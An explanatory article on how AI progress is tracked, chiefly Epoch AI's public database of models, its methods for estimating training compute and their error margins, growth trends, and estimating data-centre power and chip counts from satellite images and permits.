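# Tracking AI progress: public databases of models and computing power, and the case for government monitoring

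## What tracking AI progress means

Tracking AI progress means keeping regular records of what goes into AI systems, what the systems can do, and what happens once people use them. The inputs are mainly computing power, chips, data and money. Capabilities are the tasks a system can carry out, such as writing a working computer program. Effects include the number of users, harm, and changes in employment. Universities, non-profit groups and state institutes all keep such records. The main public collection belongs to Epoch AI, a research non-profit that describes its database of AI models as the largest of its kind. Its mission statement, *Making sense of AI*, groups its work in nearly the same way, under the headings drivers, progress and impacts.

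### Models and the arithmetic behind them

The basic item in most of these records is the model. A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of calculations that uses them to turn an input into an output. Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of connected units. Most of their parameters are weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection.

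Developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. They run a very large number of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains. For a language model, the examples are text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (USCC, 2026), which a US commission on relations with China wrote for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may handle as "un", "believe" and "able".

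Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and people can use the model. Running a trained model is called inference. A developer pays for the main training run once, but pays for inference every time someone asks a question.

Both activities require arithmetic, which trackers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse, and "compute" on its own can also mean the chips themselves.

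A model's total training compute can be estimated from its hardware and training time. The developers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, reported training it for five to six days on two graphics chips. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of a 2018 blog post, assumes that the chips ran for 5.5 days at 33% of their maximum speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second each, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI also counted the network's operations directly and got a similar figure, 4.7 × 10¹⁷. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues. That is roughly 200 million times AlexNet's total.

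Outsiders can learn more about a model if its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, and count its parameters. Open-source is a stricter term, since it also requires the code and the training data. A closed model is available only through the developer's service, or not at all, and its parameter count and training compute are often secret. When they are, Epoch AI has to estimate them from indirect evidence, such as the type of chip and the length of the training run.

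Capabilities need a different measure, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that allows models to be compared on the same test. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, programming, image recognition and many other areas. USCC cautions Congress that a high score does not always carry over to real use, especially when the test is narrow or easy to game, and that there is no single global standard for benchmarks.

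### Why a reading of one is not a reading of another

Training compute is a useful but imperfect measure of how good AI has become. OpenAI argued in 2018 that better algorithms, more data and more compute all drive AI forward, that compute is by far the easiest of the three to count, and that within many areas more of it seemed to lead predictably to better performance. But methods change, and the relation between compute and performance holds only while they stay roughly the same.

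OpenAI's own list includes a counterexample, the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the network design behind most of today's leading models, the transformer. Training the transformer took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a neural translation system on the same page used nearly 900 times as much. A ranking of research from those years by compute would have placed the transformer far down.

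There is also a newer reason why training compute is an incomplete measure of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from techniques developers apply after the initial training and from extra computing at the time of use. Many recent models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better in mathematics, programming and science when they have more computing for those steps. A record of the initial training run doesn't include these gains. The same model can do better or worse at a task depending on how much computing its user pays for.

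Growth in one input also does not show how fast another is growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of findings from 2026, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Tracking only raw capacity would have missed more than half of the growth in the capacity to run agents.

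Capabilities are an even weaker guide to effects. Results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Leading systems matched or beat experts on standard examinations in law and chemistry, but the evidence up to December 2025 showed no effect on overall employment and only some sign of falling demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations, such as writing. Benchmark scores also cannot explain why adoption differs between countries, because a model's score is the same in all of them. At least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, but the share was above half the population in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

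Changes in AI's effects also don't reliably indicate changes in its capabilities. The number of users can jump because a company cuts its price or adds an existing model to a popular product. A rise in AI-assisted fraud may mean that more criminals have started using existing tools.

A company must buy chips before it can train a model on them, and it must train the model before anyone can use or misuse it. Inputs such as chips can therefore give the earliest warning of progress. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) says that inputs "may sometimes" show important progress before performance scores or deployed systems do. This seems a good reason to track inputs closely, but alongside the other two measures.

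### Measurement and monitoring

Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, wrote their paper to persuade governments to track AI progress themselves. They also distinguish measurement from monitoring, a distinction that applies to every tracker. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Monitoring means repeating the same measurement regularly so that changes become visible.

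Inflation, a figure that governments already rely on, shows the difference between a single measurement and tracking. Suppose a statistician adds up the shop prices of a fixed basket of goods in March. The statistician can learn almost nothing about the economy from that total alone. To calculate inflation, the statistician has to price the same basket again later and compare the two totals. If the second basket held more expensive goods, the total would rise even if no price had changed.

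AI trackers face a severe form of the basket problem. The training compute of one model is a single measurement, but a claim such as "training compute doubles every six months" requires a series of different models, each of which someone chose to include. Benchmarks have a similar problem. A test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so a harder test must replace it, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones unless somebody works out how to link them.

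A good series of measurements is still worth the effort. Whittlestone and Clark point out that a government with several series can compare their trends. It could then see, for example, if AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, which no single measurement would show, and put money into defence.

### From a blog post to a public database

Public tracking of training compute began in earnest on 16 May 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute*, the OpenAI blog post that contains the AlexNet calculation. They estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known AI systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Growth at the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing performance doubles about every two years,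 would have produced a sevenfold increase. OpenAI later extended the series back to 1959 and found that training compute had roughly followed Moore's law before 2012.

The 3.4-month figure did not hold for long. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list and argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the language model with the highest training compute of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system that held the record for 2017. Two analyses of overlapping lists, made within three years of each other, had reached nearly opposite conclusions.

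Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, tried to settle the matter with more data. They assembled 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and found three trends where earlier work had assumed one or two:

| Trend | Models in the estimate | Doubling time | Range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months |
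| Deep learning, regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off in the early 2010s. The large-scale trend starts with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program of late 2015, and consists of models that big companies trained with 10 to 100 times more compute than was usual at the time. This explains the earlier disagreement, because a single line through the small models of 2012 and the giant ones of 2017 is very steep, while a line that starts among the giant models is almost flat.

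OpenAI and Sevilla and colleagues estimated the compute of individual models by the same methods, so the difference in their results came mostly from which models they chose and how they divided them. The 2022 division is also questionable, because Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by intuition and only afterwards justified the choice with a statistical threshold. They say that they are not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth among large models might be noise, which is plausible with only 16 models. The broader finding, that training compute grew several times faster after about 2010 than before, is firmer.

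The dataset's compilers started as volunteers in 2021 and founded Epoch AI in April 2022 to continue the work. *Announcing Epoch* lists seven founders, including all six people who wrote the compute paper. They then had the fairly narrow aim of forecasting when and how AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* records a staff of 13 and a single grant of $1.96 million at the end of the first year.

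The project has since grown from a list of 123 systems to a database of over 3,700 models as of 24 November 2026. Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff and $10.3 million raised in 2025, when it also became legally independent of the charity that had housed it. It now also publishes data on benchmark results, data centres, chip sales, hardware and AI companies, all free to download.

Epoch AI keeps the main public record of the AI industry and also does some business with it. Most of its money comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, which made its latest grant, of $22.7 million, in October 2026. But Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models Epoch AI tracks, and discloses that the organisation invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Epoch AI says that it does not lobby or recommend policies, and that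 it seeks full editorial independence when it takes on a client. Its disclosure is unusually detailed, which lets readers judge its independence for themselves.

Several other bodies track parts of AI progress. Stanford University's AI Index publishes an annual report of data on research, technical performance and the economy, and has commissioned some of its figures from Epoch AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests the most capable models and helped run the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests AI models.

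## Epoch AI's database of models and how it estimates training compute

The database that grew out of the 2022 compute paper has one row for each AI model, which can include the developer's name, the release date, the number of parameters, the type and number of chips, the training compute, and notes on where each figure came from. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to these fields, counts 3,731 models in late November 2026. Parameter counts are available for 64% of them and training compute for only 38%, or 1,429 models. Any trend in training compute is therefore based on little more than a third of the database, and many of those figures are estimates.

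### Which models get in

A model can enter the database only if reliable documents show that it exists, it learns from data rather than following fixed rules, and someone has trained it. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, even though it has no paper of its own. It excludes a historically important work on the theory of such machines because that work describes no trained model.

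About 30% of the models (1,128) also count as notable. A model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, has more than a million monthly users, or was the best at some worthwhile task when it came out. Epoch usually judges this last criterion by a score on a recognised benchmark, but GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, qualified through a comparison with other forecasting models on a weather database. Staff can also mark a model as notable for its historical significance or at their own discretion.

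A model also qualifies if it cost at least $1 million to train in 2023 prices, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. For example, if the most expensive model cost $500 million, a new model must have cost at least $5 million to qualify on cost.

These criteria have changed. In 2024 Epoch AI gave 1,000 citations as the threshold and did not mention cost, and its list of frequently asked questions still gives that lower number. The cost rule in particular could make compute among notable models appear to grow a little faster than it did, because the rule admits models partly for their high compute and its threshold rises as the largest models get more expensive.

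Two other subsets depend only on compute. Large-scale models are those trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, and 521 models have or may have reached that threshold. Frontier models are those that ranked among the largest by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) counts the top ten, whereas the newer guide to the fields counts the top five and marks 138 models as frontier. Because the label depends on compute and not capability, the most capable model could fall outside this subset if its developer had trained it with less compute than its competitors used.

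An automated Google search looks for new models every week, and staff add others from company announcements, news, benchmarks and literature reviews. The most prominent releases should appear within days and other major ones within two weeks, but obscure models can take months. Because the famous models added first are often large, the most recent part of a graph may look higher at first than it does after the smaller models are added.

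Coverage is also uneven. On 13 June 2026 the database had 3,545 models, of which only 215 dated from before 2010. Those early entries come mainly from textbooks and reviews, not from a systematic search. Coverage is best for language and vision since 2018, with 1,801 language models and 536 vision models, compared with 131 and 152 from 2010 to 2018. Coverage of audio and other specialised areas is probably less complete. The database is good enough to show how large language models developed, but the number of entries per year is a poor guide to how many models were produced worldwide.

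### Estimating compute from chips and training time

When a developer reports its training compute, the figure goes straight into the database. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to get a figure when the developer doesn't. The simplest is the hardware calculation that OpenAI used for AlexNet:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips in a large training run lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so utilisation is usually between 30% and 50%.

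ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, shows how the formula works. Its developer reported about 2,500 V100-days (the number of Nvidia V100 chips multiplied by the days they ran), which is 216 million seconds of chip time. A V100 can do at most 125 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI assumed, so at full speed the chips would have done 2.7 × 10²² operations. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

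If utilisation had been 50%, the estimate would have been two-thirds higher, at 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Developers rarely report utilisation, and only 63 of the 3,731 rows contain the standard measure of it.

The number format can matter more, because chips work much faster with shorter numbers. The paper on MedBERT, a medical model, reports a week of training on a single V100, but not the number format or whether training used the chip's faster circuits. Those two details could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI now uses a language model to sort entries by number format, and it misclassified 4% of a test set of 192 models.

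Sometimes Epoch AI has to guess even the training time. For GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model of February 2025, it estimated 90 to 165 days, reasoning that the run likely began in May and ended in September. That range alone changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8.

### Counting the operations

Epoch AI prefers to count a model's operations when it has enough information, since that avoids guessing the utilisation. To process one token, each connection in the network multiplies an incoming number by its weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. The forward pass, which turns a token into a prediction, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

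Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error so that the algorithm can adjust it. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Adding the two passes gives the usual shortcut for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs through the same data several times, each repetition counts again.

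Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from April 2025, needs one adjustment. It has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion of them for any one token, as its name indicates. Models of this kind are called mixtures of experts, and the formula should include only the active parameters. Epoch AI lists the model at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to about 36 trillion training tokens:

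6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who put in all 235 billion parameters would get 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times too much.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model from 2023, to check one method against the other. Its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens give an estimate of 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware calculation, with 1.72 million chip-hours and 40% utilisation, gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The results are within 10% of each other, and Epoch's database lists 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

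The shortcut works less well for some small models. The original 2017 transformer had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training, so the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's count of the operations in each layer comes to only 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Much of the difference comes from the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. They contain about 62 million parameters, but looking up an entry takes no arithmetic.

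Two conventions affect every figure in the database. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so a developer that counts the pair as one will report half as much compute for the same training run. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, even though it's less precise.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When Epoch AI knows neither the chips used to train a model nor its parameter count, it can estimate training compute from benchmark scores, which even the developers of closed models nearly always publish. For each benchmark, it uses models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks for which the model has a score.

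Because training methods improve, newer models usually perform better for the same amount of compute, so a curve based on old models will overstate how much a newer one used. To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It still declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google had released later than the others, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

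Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating that compute from their scores. It estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2, which actually used 3.0 × 10²⁴, and 4.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 × 10²⁴. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. That is fairly good, but the test could only include models with known compute, and the method is meant for models whose developers are more secretive and may train them differently.

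Estimates of this kind are useless for studying how compute affects benchmark scores. Suppose a company discovers a better training method and needs only 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a score for which its competitors need 4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's method would estimate that the company's model also used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a plot of scores against compute would place the model on the usual curve and would not show the company's improvement. Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to exclude such estimates from these analyses, and the database records the estimation method for each model so that they can.

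The method also fails for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through many steps before they answer. Their scores depend partly on the computing they do while answering, but the curve relates scores to training compute alone.

### How wrong an estimate can be

Most rows carry one of three confidence labels. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each label has stood for a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The label applies to the least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, usually compute.

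A factor of 31 is large enough to reverse the order of two models. If model A has an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP and model B has one of 10²⁶, both speculative, B seems to have used ten times as much compute. But the interval for A reaches up to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is the true value and B's estimate is correct, A used about three times as much as B.

How often would the ranking be wrong? The answer depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chances are as follows:

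| Label of both models | 90% interval | Chance of a wrong ranking if one estimate is 2 times the other | Chance of a wrong ranking if one estimate is 10 times the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 24% | 1% |
| Likely | within 10× | 36% | 12% |
| Speculative | within about 31× | 41% | 22% |

If two models' compute estimates are speculative and differ by a factor of two, the ranking is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. It is more reliable if the errors are related. For example, if Epoch AI has assumed too low a utilisation for both models, both estimates are too low, but the ranking still holds.

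The labels are also coarse. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because the figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. Taken literally, the label means the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Few people would defend either extreme, since the bottom of that range is below the figure for Llama 2-70B and the top is above the figure for every model in the list of notable models up to September 2025.

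Epoch AI's estimates can change considerably, as they did for GPT-4.5. Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, about seven times as much. Its list that runs to September 2025 has GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ and Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 3 still ranks higher, but by a factor of only 1.7.

Trends over many years are more reliable than comparisons between two models, because random errors partly cancel out across hundreds of entries. An error that affected all recent closed models in the same direction would not cancel out, and Epoch AI has to assume that no such error exists.

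### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its latest figure, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. This means it doubles every 5.2 months. The estimate uses the top five models by compute. At this rate, a threefold error in a model's compute corresponds to about eight months of progress at the frontier, and a 31-fold error to more than two years.

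Different choices of models and years produce different rates:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models in all fields | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models in all fields | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2× |
| Top ten models in all fields | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top ten in all fields, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
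| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Top five language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

The rate of 9.5 for notable language models is the outlier. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI explained that language models started much smaller than the leading game-playing and vision systems and grew unusually fast until they caught up around 2020. Anyone who projected that rate into the future would have mistaken a temporary catch-up for the normal pace of growth.

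Individual entries can also change the result. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017, lowers the estimated growth rate at the frontier after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3. Both needed huge amounts of compute to play simulated games against themselves, and Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate as atypical. Their compute figures have since fallen sharply. The argument in 2021 over whether growth had stalled depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero's figure, which is now hundreds of times smaller. In the 2021 comparison, GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but in the list up to September 2025 it has used nearly 480 times as much. The list does not explain the change, but the newer figure probably leaves out the simulated games.

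The finding of rapid growth has held up better. As a check, Epoch AI projected growth of four- or fivefold a year from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020). This gave between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and the estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. But Epoch AI chose those rates after seeing the later models. The data available before GPT-3 would have supported any rate between three- and sevenfold a year.

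The increase in training compute comes from more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. Developers should reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so growth may slow unless companies add chips faster.

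In September 2026, the largest known training run in the database was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one would have reached around 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. The database doesn't show whether the record stood for more than a year or some developer broke it without publishing enough for an estimate.

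### GPT-5 and the compute that a training total misses

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Staying on trend would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP for the initial training alone, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, a model from earlier the same year that it outperformed at coding, search and many other tasks.

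The conclusion is an inference, because the exact numbers are uncertain and the list up to September 2025 has no figure for GPT-5. It depends on an account of how OpenAI used its computing power. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to make it more useful. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to success, and fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples. Until 2024, most language models received about 100 times more pre-training than post-training.

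Around September 2024, developers of reasoning models found ways to use much more compute in post-training. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less because the starting amount was so small. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give similar performance. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate from limited data.

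Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 because post-training a model of that size would have taken more time, experiments and high-quality data than OpenAI had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. This explanation seems plausible, but Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from the outside.

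Even leaving GPT-5 aside, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. The trend in the largest training runs no longer matched the trend in the best models, so the fivefold growth rate describes only the largest runs.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, after which any large increase has to raise the total as well. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless a lack of good training data prevented it.

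The shift to post-training also makes the total harder to interpret. The database has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, but only 260 of its 3,731 rows have a figure there. Even when the total is complete, a big change in a model can add little to it. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, and the database lists 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3. The difference is less than 20%, well within the error of most estimates, even though R1 reasons step by step and V3 is an ordinary language model.

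A model also learns a different amount from an operation in reinforcement learning than from one in pre-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can learn at most 16 bits from each token early in pre-training and about 3 bits by the end. If the only feedback in reinforcement learning is whether an answer was right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit for the entire attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. This is compatible with the high returns that Epoch AI describes, because a bit about whether the model solved the problem can be more useful than many bits about which word comes next. But two models with the same total training compute can have learned very different amounts.

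As with AlphaGo, training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning raises the question of whether to count the compute used to generate the attempts the algorithm learns from. Similarly, if a company uses a large model to write training examples for a small one, the small model's total could reasonably include the compute that went into the large one, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it is hard to say where to stop counting.

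A training total also leaves out the compute used to run the finished model (inference) and the experiments that come before the final training run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users. GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's spending and projections that the company's research and training compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their research spending when they prepared to sell shares to the public, and Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of it at both. Since September 2026, when it published *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing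 capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates come from data on companies and their chips instead of individual models.

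## Counting AI hardware from satellite images, permits, sales and trade records

A developer can keep a model's training compute secret, but hardware is harder to hide. AI chips run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and cooling, and the companies that sell them report their revenue to shareholders. Epoch AI tracks this hardware in four databases. One lists individual data centres, mainly from satellite images and building permits. The other three estimate how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them, mainly from company accounts.

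### Finding a data centre and recognising it from above

Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that run chips specialised for AI and share a hardware owner or an operator. Its database covers 96 of them, mostly in the United States. Their computing equipment can draw up to 15.1 gigawatts (GW), and the sites as a whole up to 19.6 GW, which is more than New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because some equipment is always idle or under maintenance.

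The search usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or somebody else's database. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times, for example, that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Its staff searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Staff also find some sites by chance. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

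The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. It includes a planned site only once construction has begun, so its forecasts reach only two or three years ahead.

A finished data centre can look like a warehouse or factory from above, so staff look for three features together. Cooling units, which appear as boxes with fans on top, surround the building or cover its roof. Backup generators stand in rows alongside it. A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid, usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. A big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These rules have exceptions. Substations in China are often inside a plain rectangular building, and operators in hot, dry countries such as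 the United Arab Emirates may also put them indoors.

The price of a satellite image depends on how much detail it shows. Sentinel-2, a European satellite, provides free, frequent images that are sharp enough to show when builders clear land and put on roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires an image in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

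Even the cheaper images can be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with images of two sites, a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that the announcements did not always match the activity at the sites. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not fully independent support for the method.

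### What permits add

Permits can show what a company plans to build before it appears in satellite images. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI can add up these capacities to get a rough figure for the site's peak power, since operators often install enough backup to run the whole site. This figure can be far too low, because some operators install less, and backup at the largest AI data centres increasingly falls well short of peak power.

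Permit applications can also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. But companies can change their plans after filing them. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. Local governments in the United States typically have online permit databases, but what they publish varies, and a particular data centre may have no records online. Regulations differ even more between countries.

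Companies sometimes volunteer the missing facts. Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave the power capacity and the number of chips in its 2024 impact report, and Elon Musk has posted several times about xAI's data centres.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a good guide to how much power its equipment can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Staff can measure all of these in a sharp image. Two formulas then give the power:

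IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the capacity of the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's peak power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

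One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From those measurements the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building states the capacity in a different unit, as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

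144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The model was off by less than 1%. Converting cooling capacity to IT power still requires dividing by the cooling overhead. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power is between about 175 and 210 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

Estimating how much computing a site can do from its power requires knowing which chips it contains. Sometimes the owner discloses them, and otherwise Epoch AI looks up which chips the company was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, the database lists a Google building that opened in early 2026 as having a mix of two generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip.

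The next step is to divide the IT power by the power needed for each chip:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the equipment around the chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers, their product is 1.74.

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and uses chips that draw 1,200 watts each, roughly the figure for the chips in a GB200 server:

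100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 47,900 chips

Each of these chips can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, compared with 1.979 × 10¹⁵ for an Nvidia H100. One chip therefore counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the site has about 121,000 H100-equivalents in total. This is close to the ratio at a real site, Stargate Abilene, where Epoch AI estimates 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or 124,000 per 100 MW.

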